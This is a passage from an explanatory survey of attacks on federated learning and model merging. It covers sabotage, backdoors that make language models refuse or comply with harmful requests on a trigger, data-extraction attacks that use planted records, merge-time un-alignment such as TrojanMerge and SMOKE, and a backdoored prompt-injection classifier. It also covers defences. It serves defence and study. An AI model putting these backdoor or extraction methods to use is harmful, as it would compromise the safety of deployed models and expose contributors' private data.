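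If 100 participants send the same values in the same proportions, the error is still 1/9. Adding participants lowers the limit only if the share of dishonest participants falls. With one attacker among 100 participants, the limit is 1/98.

More records per participant also help, because they bring the honest updates closer together. When everyone's data come from the same source, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of the trimmed mean as roughly

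dishonest share ÷ √(records per participant) + 1 ÷ √(total records)

Adding participants shrinks only the second term. Giving each participant four times as many records halves both.

Specific rules do worse than the theoretical limit. For ten participants and one attacker, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas give κ values between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for a MultiKrum that averages nine updates. The ranges overlap, but MultiKrum has also done better in experiments. The original Krum's guarantee against f attackers requires at least 2f + 3 participants, so, as *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out, a group of four has no guarantee against even one attacker.

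Training can tolerate a smaller share of dishonest participants when participants' data differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this share must be below 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the disagreement between honest participants grows as their average update gets larger. This limit is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1 and one sixth when B is 2. The minimum error also rises with B. With three dishonest participants among ten, it is four times as large when B is 1 as when B is 0.

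Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, report that Krum and the median can effectively counter crude sabotage, such as random or reversed updates. Saboteurs are more effective when their updates stay within the normal range. Suppose six honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and four saboteurs all send 0.8. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.85, although no single update looks suspicious.

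### Honest participants with rare data

In the earlier example of ten hospitals, nine sent 5 and one with unusual patients honestly sent −5. The mean is 4, but the median is 5, so using the median gives the tenth hospital no effect on the model. Krum would also ignore its update.

Screening can make a model worse even when every participant is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes training in which the median and Krum rules always follow the common classes of data and ignore the rare ones. It proves that on some problems these rules never reach the best solution, however many participants there are. Screening could therefore leave patients with a rare disease with a worse model.

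Newer filters have the same problem. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) notes that a method that improves on Krum by removing outliers step by step still rejects legitimate updates from participants with unusual data. *SpectralKrum* adds that honest variation may be close to the threshold at which a filter flags an update, which leaves little margin for detecting attacks. In its experiments, a version of Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across attacks, less than the simple median did.

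One remedy, from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), is to average the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. The group averages are more alike than the individual updates, so the rule discards fewer honest contributions. But an attacker corrupts the average of its whole group, so the rule can tolerate fewer attackers.

Another method, FLTrust, compares updates with one that the server computes from its own trusted data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *BackFed* that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding such data. The method would help the tenth hospital only if the server's data included patients like that hospital's. A group that uses any of these filters shouldn't treat a rejected update as proof of dishonesty. It could first test the update on the kind of cases the participant says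 it has.

### Why backdoors are harder to stop

Sabotage lowers the shared model's accuracy, which gives other contributors a reason to investigate or leave. A backdoor can leave accuracy intact, so the contributor who planted it can keep using the model while the others keep trusting it. The update that plants the backdoor can also pass as honest training, as it could under Gauntlet.

In some of the early attacks that Abad and colleagues survey, one participant planted a backdoor in a single round of training. Later researchers produced backdoors that lasted longer or that several participants planted together.

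Some of those results were too favourable to the attacker. Dao and colleagues found programming errors in published attacks, and one attack became much less effective once they fixed its code. They also found an error that had weakened a defence in a comparison. Selecting participants at random for each round makes attacks harder. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 participants per round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

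Chen and colleagues then tested backdoors with 1–10% dishonest participants, random selection and no defence. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. Results on tables of data were erratic, and adding attackers didn't always make the backdoor more successful. In one case the backdoor worked only in a setting where ordinary accuracy collapsed, which would have exposed the attack.

Two other papers suggest that a small share of dishonest participants can be enough to plant a backdoor. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) treats 0.1–1% as the practical range and argues that an attacker needs only a small, bounded number of participants. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a backdoor in an image classifier was strong at 10%. It worked almost every time at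 15% and 25%, and later honest training didn't remove it.

Random selection doesn't protect a small consortium whose members all take part in every round. One dishonest company among ten already makes up 10% of the participants each time.

### Backdoors in federated language models

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters with ten participants, up to four of them dishonest. The dishonest participants planted backdoors that made the models refuse requests, answer negatively, misjudge film reviews or comply with harmful requests. Two older defences, FLAME and FreqFed, usually made little difference. The most successful refusal backdoor in Llama 2 worked 91% of the time under plain averaging, 89% under FLAME and 90% under FreqFed.

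FedGraph, the paper's own defence, looks for updates that are too similar. Honest participants have different data, so their updates vary, while participants who plant the same backdoor push the model in the same direction. The server links every pair of updates whose directions are very similar. It then describes each participant by its position in the resulting network and excludes participants that don't fit the majority pattern.

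The screening method reduced the refusal backdoor's success from 91% to 0%. Its detection accuracy averaged 95.5%, and it wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest participants. These errors are more likely to fall repeatedly on the same unusual participant than to be random. If they were random, an honest participant would lose about one update in 43.

According to the paper's summary, FedGraph consistently kept attack success below 10%, but the detailed results include exceptions. One backdoor for harmful requests still worked 21% of the time in Llama 2, and one for refusals worked 18% of the time. For film reviews, the rates were 29–50%, but they were about the same without the trigger, so most of these apparent successes were probably ordinary mistakes.

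FedGraph may also work less well for a group of rivals, because the method looks for agreement among attackers and such a group may contain only one.

Backdoors can also get in when every participant is honest. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied an outsider who contaminates public data that the participants then train on, in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Ten participants fine-tuned a language model, and 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The backdoors worked 93–99.5% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed largely intact. Even with only 2% of the examples poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 70% of the time.

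Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed when more than half did. FreqFed did much better here than in the FedGraph tests, probably because Zhao and colleagues gave all participants similar data, which makes a poisoned update stand out. Penalties wouldn't help, since the participants don't know they are doing anything wrong. Participants would have to check third-party data before training on it.

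### When the server sees only the sum

Every rule so far requires the server to see individual updates, but secure aggregation hides them to protect training data. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates. With the ten updates from the first example, the server learns that the sum is 109, but it can't tell whether one participant sent 100 or all ten sent 10.9.

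Of the 14 platforms in the earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues, about half list secure aggregation, three list Krum or a similar rule, and only IBM FL and Flower list both. A platform that offers both may not be able to use them together.

Participants can partly solve this by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that their updates stay within a size limit. The proof convinces the server that an update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. If the limit in the example were 2, the attacker could raise the mean only to 1.1. But the limit has to be high enough to allow large honest updates, and a backdoor that needs only a small change would still pass.

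The proofs also require participants to send more data. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each participant sends a commitment for every parameter, which is a sealed value that the participant can't change later. At 32 bytes each, the commitments for an adapter with 16.8 million weights would take up about 537 megabytes per update. The proofs themselves are short because a participant can combine them. The scheme also has to stop outsiders from submitting updates, and its basic way of doing so reveals who takes part in each round.

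Computing the proofs also takes work, so designers keep the statements being proved simple, according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026). Extra messages can slow training further. *Armadillo* (2025) reports that an earlier scheme, ACORN-robust, needs at least six rounds of messages for one aggregation, and more as the group grows. It also notes that, for some earlier protocols, researchers haven't proved that privacy holds once update checks are added.

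A less demanding compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the group averages. If the ten participants form five pairs, the pair with the attacker averages about 50 and the others about 1, so the median is still about 1. But each update is then combined with only one other, which hides it less well. Three attackers in different pairs could also control the median, whereas it would take at least five if the updates were not paired.

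Whoever screens the updates must also be trustworthy. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a dishonest server can plant a backdoor in a federated language model with almost no change in the quality of the model's answers. The server used text it had reconstructed from participants' updates to do this, which is another reason to hide the updates from the server.

### Finding who planted a backdoor

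To find out who planted a backdoor, the group can remove each contributor's data from the model in turn and check whether the bad behaviour disappears. This fails if two contributors planted the same backdoor, because removing one contributor's data leaves the other's backdoor in place.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. The system saves a compressed record of each example's push during training. When the model makes a suspicious mistake, UTrace calculates which push would have made that mistake more likely, then looks for training examples that pushed the same way. A contributor's score is the average similarity of its closest matches (32 in the main image tests). The score doesn't fall when several contributors hold the same poisoned examples.

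The tests used ten contributors, one to four of them malicious. These are the shares of malicious contributors that UTrace identified in an image classifier:

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup of images | 72% | 24% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 35% | 0.2% |
| Correct labels, aimed at particular images | 50% | 0% |

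UTrace falsely accused at most 0.1% of honest contributors, and at most 0.02% in the first test. Its accusations are therefore good evidence against someone who planted an obvious backdoor, but its failure to find a culprit doesn't clear anyone. It also ranked malicious contributors near the top even when their scores were too low for an accusation, so it can help a group decide whom to investigate.

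UTrace was built for a system in which contributors give their data in encrypted form to several servers, which train the model together without reading the data. In the faster version, preparing the records took 374 hours on a local network. Each trace then took under a minute, or about 105 minutes over a slower long-distance connection. In ordinary federated learning, the server doesn't hold the training examples, so participants would have to save similar records themselves, and a dishonest participant could falsify them.

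Rose and colleagues also assume that whoever reports the mistake is honest. But a firm could submit a misleading report to get a rival expelled. A group should therefore reproduce the mistake itself and hear from the accused firm before acting.

### Removing the damage

Expelling an attacker doesn't repair the model, and subtracting the attacker's updates isn't enough either, because later honest updates were responses to the attack. Suppose honest participants move a weight halfway towards 2 in each round, starting from 0. Without an attack, the weight is 1 after the first round and 1.5 after the second. If an attacker adds 1 in the first round, the weight reaches 2, so the honest participants don't change it in the second. Subtracting the attacker's 1 then leaves the weight at 1 instead of 1.5.

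The most reliable repair is to go back to a version of the model from before the attacker joined and retrain it without the attacker. The other participants then have to repeat their work since that point, which is 40 rounds if the attacker joined in round 61 of 100. The server must also have kept old versions, and retraining can't remove a backdoor that came from contaminated public data unless the participants clean their data first.

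If the group doesn't know who was responsible, it can find out when the backdoor appeared by testing saved versions with the known trigger. If it halves the range each time, it would need about seven tests for 100 versions. But the backdoors that Chen and colleagues measured often varied in strength from round to round, so it is safer to go back further than the first version that fails.

FedRecover is meant to avoid some of the repeated work by using past updates to rebuild the model. Chen and colleagues cite tests in which it did very well on simple, balanced image sets such as handwritten digits but struggled with more varied photographs. These results are weak support for using it on a language model. Methods that clean a finished model aren't a dependable substitute for screening either, since Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks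 from another.

Even a successful repair changes only the server's copy. Participants who have already installed the backdoored version need to know which version it was, how to recognise the trigger and where to get the replacement.

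## Protecting contributors' data from one another

Screening for false updates may not detect a participant who joins to read other members' data, because that participant may never send one. The information they want is in the versions of the model that every participant receives.

### What an honest participant can read

As in the example of the two hospitals, a participant can subtract its own contribution from the average update. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered whole sentences from what remains. Their attack works out which words appeared in the other participants' data, builds candidate sentences, and checks whether the update each one would have caused is present in the average. It then subtracts the effect of each confirmed sentence, which makes the rest easier to find.

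In one test on short film reviews, the attacker recovered 100 of the other participants' 128 sentences word for word, with no false matches. The first pass found only 51. The attacker recovered 41–43% of sentences when the average covered 512, and the rate approached zero when it covered far more. Averaging over many sentences therefore gives some protection, but a small consortium shouldn't rely on it. The full attack works on only one family of language models, and a reduced version is less precise on others.

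### How planted data make a model reveal more

An attacker can learn more by contributing data chosen to expose a particular record. Suppose a model labels each case by a majority vote of the three most similar training records, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient, labelled "ill", is in the data. The attacker contributes one copy of the patient's record labelled "ill", one labelled "healthy", and a near-copy labelled "healthy". When asked to label the patient's record, the model uses the real record and the two exact copies if the patient is in the data, and the vote is two to one for "ill". Otherwise, the near-copy gets the third vote and the model answers "healthy".

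Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, prove that this works for such models and apply the same idea to neural networks. Their attacker contributes data once and can then only query the finished model. In one example, the attacker planted 16 mislabelled copies of a photograph of a ship. The model's confidence in the correct label was then between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original photograph was in the training data, but never above 2.4% if it wasn't. Without the planted copies, confidence was almost 100% in both cases.

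Planted data made several kinds of attack 8 to 39 times as effective:

| What the attacker wanted to know | Planted items | Without planting | With planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a photograph was in the training data | 8 | 7% detected | 59% detected |
| A person's gender in census data | 16 | 1% detected | 30% detected |
| A six-digit secret in text | 64 | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

The detection rates are for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The eight photographs made up only about 0.03% of the training data. The result for text is less general, because the attacker also chose the words that came before the secret. When the attacker couldn't choose them, planting reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of only about 3.5.

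Contributors are at risk even if their records are typical. For the photographs that were hardest to detect, four planted copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a partnership in which one of two parties supplied half the data and gave all its records the same label. That party could then detect half of the other's records with a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 24% without this relabeling.

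### Extracting secrets the attacker has never seen

Those attacks require some knowledge of the record or the text around the secret, and many of them only confirm a guess. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that made language models produce the secret directly. The attacker knows the form of a record, such as a sentence giving a named person's Social Security number, but not the number itself. The attacker trains the model to treat many wrong numbers as unlikely. When an honest participant then trains the model on the real record, the true number stands out and the model memorises it.

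In the federated test, one attacker among ten participants targeted 100 secrets held by the others. A secret counted as exposed if the model produced it more than half the time when given the surrounding text. Across nine language models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attack raised the share of exposed secrets from 0–7% to 83–100%. Average scores on ordinary tests barely changed for eight of the models. In ordinary training, an attacker who could only contribute data still exposed 54–100% of the secrets.

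The federated test made memorisation more likely, because participants trained on their records ten times in each of 80 rounds. A project that trains on each record fewer times would probably leak less.

The group may also be able to screen out the attacker. In a test with one small model, the filters MultiKrum and FreqFed missed the attacker. A third filter, AlignIns, which compares the directions of updates, caught it without rejecting honest participants. But AlignIns needs to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

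### Learning about a whole group

A company may care less about single records than about what the pooled data reveal about its business. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of small companies that train a spam filter together. One of them might want to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone, which could show whether their business is going badly.

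The attacker makes the model's answers depend on the statistic it wants. Suppose honest participants contribute 900 records to a model that predicts high or low income, and 40% of the people with some attribute have high incomes. The attacker adds 100 records of people with that attribute, all labelled "high":

| Honest records with the attribute | Labelled "high", including the attacker's 100 | Labelled "low" | Likely prediction |
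|---|---|---|---|
| 270 (30%) | 208 | 162 | High |
| 630 (70%) | 352 | 378 | Low |

The attacker can now query the model about people with the attribute to find out which percentage is closer to the truth.

In the experiments, the attacker had to guess which of two percentages was correct, such as whether 5% or 10% of the emails were negative. When it planted about 10% of the data, it guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. The attack worked even for a random attribute unrelated to the model's task. An earlier attack that had access to the model's full weights but planted no data did little better than chance on that attribute.

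Most of these tests used simple models and only 1,000 or 2,000 training records. The attack became less accurate as neural networks got deeper, although more training data helped restore its accuracy. The attacker also needed similar data of its own to train hundreds of practice models, but a competitor in the same industry might well have such data.

### Private data in merged models

An attacker who contributes a model to a merge can expose data that another contributor's model has memorised. In *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise 200 people's email addresses and then to refuse requests for personal data. The attacker, who knew the names but not the addresses, contributed a model trained to start answering such requests. This model made up 20% of the merge.

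Before merging, the five victim models revealed at most 3.5% of the addresses. Afterwards they revealed about 76% if the researchers had used one method of refusal training, and 42–70% if they had used another. The attacker only needed to ask the merged model questions. Refusal training had hidden the addresses without removing them from the weights.

Testing the merged model's skills may not expose the attack. When Lu and colleagues built the malicious model from a programming model, the merged model scored 27.8% on one programming test, close to the original programming model's 27.6%, but still revealed 27% of the addresses.

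Merging with an attacker's model increases leakage less when the victim's model already leaks. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rise of 3.9% in leaked personal data across four models. In one model fine-tuned on emails, the attacker's instruction extracted 1.8% of personal details before the merge and 32% afterwards. But an older attack, which gives the model the text preceding a missing detail, already extracted 20.3% from the unmerged model.

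### What each defence covers

Secure aggregation protects participants from the server. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) considers attackers, including a curious server and a competing company, who see one participant's updates and try to rebuild that participant's training text. *TriShield* (2026) considers a server that also prepares the starting model in a way that makes this reconstruction easier.

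Secure aggregation does not protect against a participant who receives the finished model. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack uses only the average, which every participant can calculate. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about secure multiparty computation, in which parties train on their combined data without showing it to one another. An attacker can follow that protocol exactly and still contribute harmful data.

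Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so apart from δ, one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. If a test for a patient's record gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time, it can detect the real record at most 0.27% of the time, compared with 59% for the attack on photographs.

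Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. The limit holds even if an attacker plants misleading records in the training data, because it covers every possible dataset. If a hospital trains its model with differential privacy, the limit also still applies after someone merges that model with a malicious one.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the weights in a training step (clipping), then adds random noise. The noise is essential. Shrikanth and colleagues found that clipping alone left the number of recovered sentences at 100, while adding noise to the updates reduced it to zero at every noise level they tried.

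Al Mamun and colleagues found that DP-SGD stopped their poisoned model from producing secrets, but they claim a second attack gets around it by comparing the model's loss on many candidate numbers. Their results don't show this at a meaningful level of privacy. The true number ranked first only when there was so little noise that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it ranked in the top 100, and the model already performed poorly, with a loss of 4.81 compared with 0.68 normally. Even that guarantee allows an outcome to become about 22,000 times more likely, so it is consistent with some leakage.

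Chase and colleagues point out that differential privacy for records doesn't hide group statistics, such as the share of emails that are negative, because these hardly depend on any one record. A company that considers such a statistic secret may have to keep the relevant data out of the pool.

### What privacy costs

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy two language models lost. The task in this table is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and random guessing would score about 33%. The detection limits follow from the definition, leaving out δ:

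| ε | Highest possible detection rate with 0.1% false alarms | Accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 100% | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 48.3% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 47.2% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 46.2% | 78.9% |

Most of the loss comes from using differential privacy at all. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 3 adds at most about two percentage points to the loss and gives a far stronger privacy guarantee, so a group that accepts the initial loss has little reason to stop at ε = 8.

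Sometimes the noise also prevents overfitting. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), models fine-tuned privately on clinical text predicted general text better than one trained without privacy. That test used only 50 sentences, none of them clinical, so it doesn't show that the private models were better at medical work. *VaultGemma* (2025), which introduced the then-largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start, reports that privately trained models are still less useful than those trained without privacy.

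Privacy loss also adds up over rounds. If each round has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives an ε of 10 after 100 rounds. A standard tighter bound gives about 5.9, with δ at one in 100,000. Retraining on the same records next year adds to the total, so the group needs a limit on total privacy loss over the life of the data, as well as a limit for each model.

The group must also decide what unit the privacy guarantee covers. If a patient has ten records and the guarantee covers each at ε = 1, the patient as a whole has a weaker guarantee of ε = 10. Protecting all of a patient's data as a single unit is safer.

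Protecting a whole hospital is much harder because the noise has to hide the hospital's entire update, which makes up a tenth of the average when ten hospitals take part. With 10,000 participants, each contributes a ten-thousandth, so the same protection needs a thousandth as much noise in the average. Privacy for whole participants therefore suits a keyboard app with many users better than a small consortium. This kind of privacy would limit what the model reveals about one company's share of negative emails, but not about the share in the whole pool.

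A hospital that adds all its own noise doesn't have to trust the server, but if ten hospitals do this, their combined noise is about 3.2 times as large as if a trusted server added it once. The penalties for false updates would also fall on honest hospitals that add noise to protect their patients.

### Limiting queries and access

Limits on queries have the advantage of not affecting training, but they only work if users don't have the weights. A participant in federated learning has its own copy of the model and can query it without limit. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* notes that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while users of a hosted model see only its outputs. A group that hosts its model may therefore need to add less noise than one that distributes it.

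For a hosted model, the right limit on access depends on the attack. To find the six-digit secret, Tramèr and colleagues had the model score all one million possible numbers before making their 230 guesses. Hiding the scores or allowing only 1,000 queries would block that method, but not the attack by Chase and colleagues, which used no scores and needed only 500 to 1,000 queries. A model that produces a memorised secret half the time has a 75% chance of revealing it within two queries.

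A malicious model in a merge can also weaken the defence of hiding the model's scores. With one Llama model, Guo and colleagues found that before the merge, an attacker who saw only text answers could not tell whether a passage was in the training data. After the merge, such an attacker could tell about as well as one who used the model's scores. Per-account limits are an even weaker defence if one party can open several accounts.

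### Testing for leaks before release

A consortium can estimate leakage by planting canaries, which are invented secrets in the same format as real ones, and trying to recover them:

1. Each member adds canaries to its training data, some once and some several times, and keeps a similar set out of training.
2. One member plays the attacker and contributes data designed to expose the canaries. Tramèr and colleagues warn that tests with ordinary canaries can understate what an attacker could learn by planting data.
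3. After training, the testers try to extract the canaries with the same access that real participants or users will have. For a federated model, this includes the weights from every round. They should check several random answers as well as the most likely one, as *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* does with ten.
4. They also check whether they can distinguish the canaries used in training from those left out.
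5. If the model will be part of a merge, they repeat the test after merging it with one trained to answer requests for personal data. Otherwise refusals could hide a leak.

The number of canaries limits what the test can show. If none of 100 canaries leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unused canaries with no false alarms.

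The test can also expose mistakes in the privacy software. If the group has set ε to 1 but the testers reliably detect 5% of the canaries with 0.1% false alarms, the guarantee has failed, because they should detect at most 0.27% at that false-alarm rate. Members worried about group statistics need a separate test. They can train models on datasets that differ in the relevant percentage and check whether an attacker can tell the models apart.

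If canaries leak, the group should remove unnecessary personal details from the data or add more noise, then retrain from a version that was not trained on the original records. Training the leaking model to refuse questions would leave the secrets in its weights.

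## Testing models and adapters before merging them

Someone who merges downloaded models or attaches a stranger's adapter has to decide whether to rely on weights that somebody else trained. Besides leaking data, which the tests in the previous section cover, the finished model might respond to a hidden trigger or stop refusing harmful requests.

According to Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, someone testing an adapter before merging it usually has the adapter's weights, the base model and a description of the task, and can run any test they like. They usually don't have the training data, don't know what a trigger would look like, and can't check who made the adapter.

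### What attackers have achieved

Researchers showed in 2024 that a backdoor can survive merging. BadMerging demonstrated this with image classifiers, and LoRATK showed that an attacker can train one malicious adapter and merge it into many others built for legitimate tasks. In 2025, Merge Hijacking demonstrated the same threat in language models that classify text.

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Merge Hijacking that makes a model answer harmful requests when they contain a trigger phrase. Merging the malicious model with one honest model produced a model that answered 73–93% of such requests. With two honest models, the rate fell to 7% or less under two merging methods but stayed at 92% under a third. An ordinary safety test would have exposed this attack before merging, because the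 malicious model alone answered about 60% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

Two attacks from 2026 are harder to notice because the harm appears mainly after merging. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, present TrojanMerge, in which the attacker supplies both models and needs no trigger. They measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model answered:

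| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone, before and after modification | 3%, 26% | 1%, 23% | 25%, 23% |
| Second model alone, before and after modification | 8%, 29% | 2%, 3% | 22%, 26% |
| Merge of the original models | 2% | 3% | 24% |
| Merge of the modified models | 72% | 81% | 85% |

An invented example shows how merging two fairly safe models can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when its safety score is above 5, and the base model scores 10. Two contributions each lower the score by 3. Either one alone leaves it at 7, so the model still refuses. Adding both in full lowers it to 4, and the merged model complies.

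If whoever does the merge halves both contributions, the score stays at 7. TrojanMerge shows a similar pattern, with the merged Llama 3 model answering 20% of harmful requests at 40% of full strength and 81% at full strength.

The attack is easier to detect than Li and colleagues suggest. They describe the modified models as about as safe as the originals, but three of the six were much less safe even before merging. Their scores on a general knowledge test also fell by 5 to 16 percentage points. Someone who compared them with the originals would probably have become suspicious. The merged results are also close to the attacker's best case, because the researchers searched for the merging settings that did the most damage.

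The second attack, SMOKE, needs only one malicious model. In the invented example, that model might score 5.5 on requests containing the trigger, so the small change from merging it with almost any other model lowers the score below 5. Chen and colleagues prove that such a model can be no farther from the boundary between refusing and complying than the merge moves the weights.

Researchers tested SMOKE on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Before merging, the malicious models answered none of 120 harmful requests, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two benign models, the merged models answered 86–96% of requests that contained the trigger. That count treats any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. The rate was 72–86% under a stricter count, which included only answers that another language model judged harmful.

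Adding the malicious model to a merge of Llama models raised the merge's score on ordinary safety tests from 74% to 83%. Someone trying to make their merge safer might therefore choose it.

### Why most merges stay safe

Models from honest contributors usually keep their safety training when merged. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on five ordinary tasks, such as programming and mathematics, then merged the results in pairs. The merged models still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests.

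Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, found that the result depends on the base model. They made 120 merges from three base models, adding either a mathematics model or an uncensored one, and gave each merge 400 harmful requests:

| Base model | Answered by the base | With the mathematics model | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | Below the base, lowest 9% | Up to 61% |
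| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | Below the base, lowest 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The mathematics model probably didn't make Qwen or Llama safer, because the apparent improvement came mostly from how the graders scored requests for copyrighted text. But it didn't make them less safe either. The choice of merging method hardly mattered.

These findings are compatible with the attacks. Honest contributors have no reason to lower the safety score, so their effects tend to be small and may partly cancel. If one contribution lowers a score of 10 by 1 and another raises it by 0.5, the merged model scores 9.5. A weakly aligned base model such as Mistral starts closer to the score at which it complies with harmful requests. If it starts at 6, an honest contribution that lowers the score by 1.5 is enough to make it comply.

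An attacker chooses a contribution for its effect near the line. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model there. The good record of honest merges is therefore a reason to keep merging, but it is weak evidence that a particular stranger's model is safe.

### Checking where a contribution came from

The first thing to check is where a model came from, because this takes little effort and doesn't require guessing what an attack would look like. Chen and colleagues advise getting models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology companies. A user can also verify the base model by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters the weights.

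A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its maker published. An honest maker may have unknowingly trained on contaminated public data or merged somebody else's backdoored model. It therefore helps to trace a merged model back to its components and apply the same checks to them.

TrojanMerge works only if the attacker supplies both models. This is harder if the models come from makers with separate, established reputations. Two unfamiliar usernames offer less protection, since one person may own both. The malware scans that hubs run on model files don't help here, because the danger is in what the weights do.

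### Scanning the weights

A scanner that reads only the weights can check many adapters quickly, without running them or knowing the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes one that splits an adapter's change to a weight matrix into separate directions, each with its own strength. The strongest direction has 40% of the total if the strengths are 4, 3 and 3, but 80% if they are 8, 1 and 1. Backdoors tend to produce the more concentrated pattern because they link a trigger to one simple response.

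The scanner calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, then combines the 20 numbers into a single score. The researchers trained one scanner for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three scanners classified every adapter correctly.

The test doesn't show that the scanner would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor, because the same two kinds of trigger appeared in training and testing. The researchers also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the scanner. It raised no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, that would mean almost 6,000 false alarms.

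Lelle found that a weight statistic can stop detecting poisoned adapters when the base model changes. The statistic measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread across the parts of the model. How well it detects poisoning can be measured by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The AUC was 1.0 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. It was 0.56 on a small Llama model, although a different weight statistic worked there.

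The alarm threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A user can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but still needs known clean and poisoned adapters of that rank to set a new threshold.

Ma and colleagues tried a scan for models that have lost their refusals. For each base model, they took a public version whose refusals had been removed directly, and used the difference in weights between the two to find the directions that control refusal. They then measured the share of a task vector that lay along those directions. It was about 99% for an uncensored model made in the same way and 0.1% for the mathematics and programming models.

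The scan missed a model that someone had uncensored by further training. Its share was also 0.1%, yet adding it to Qwen raised the proportion of harmful requests answered from 20% to 47%. A scan can therefore give a reason to reject a model, but passing one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Probing for hidden behaviour

Behavioural probing means running the adapter on many varied inputs and looking for unexpected changes. Lelle tested it on adapters that label messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into an AI system. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a backdoored adapter could be 95% accurate on normal messages yet label every attack as harmless when the message began with a particular reference to an internet standard.

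The test puts different phrases in front of known attacks and counts how many the adapter then calls harmless. It uses two measures:

- The average across all phrases catches backdoors that respond to many of them.
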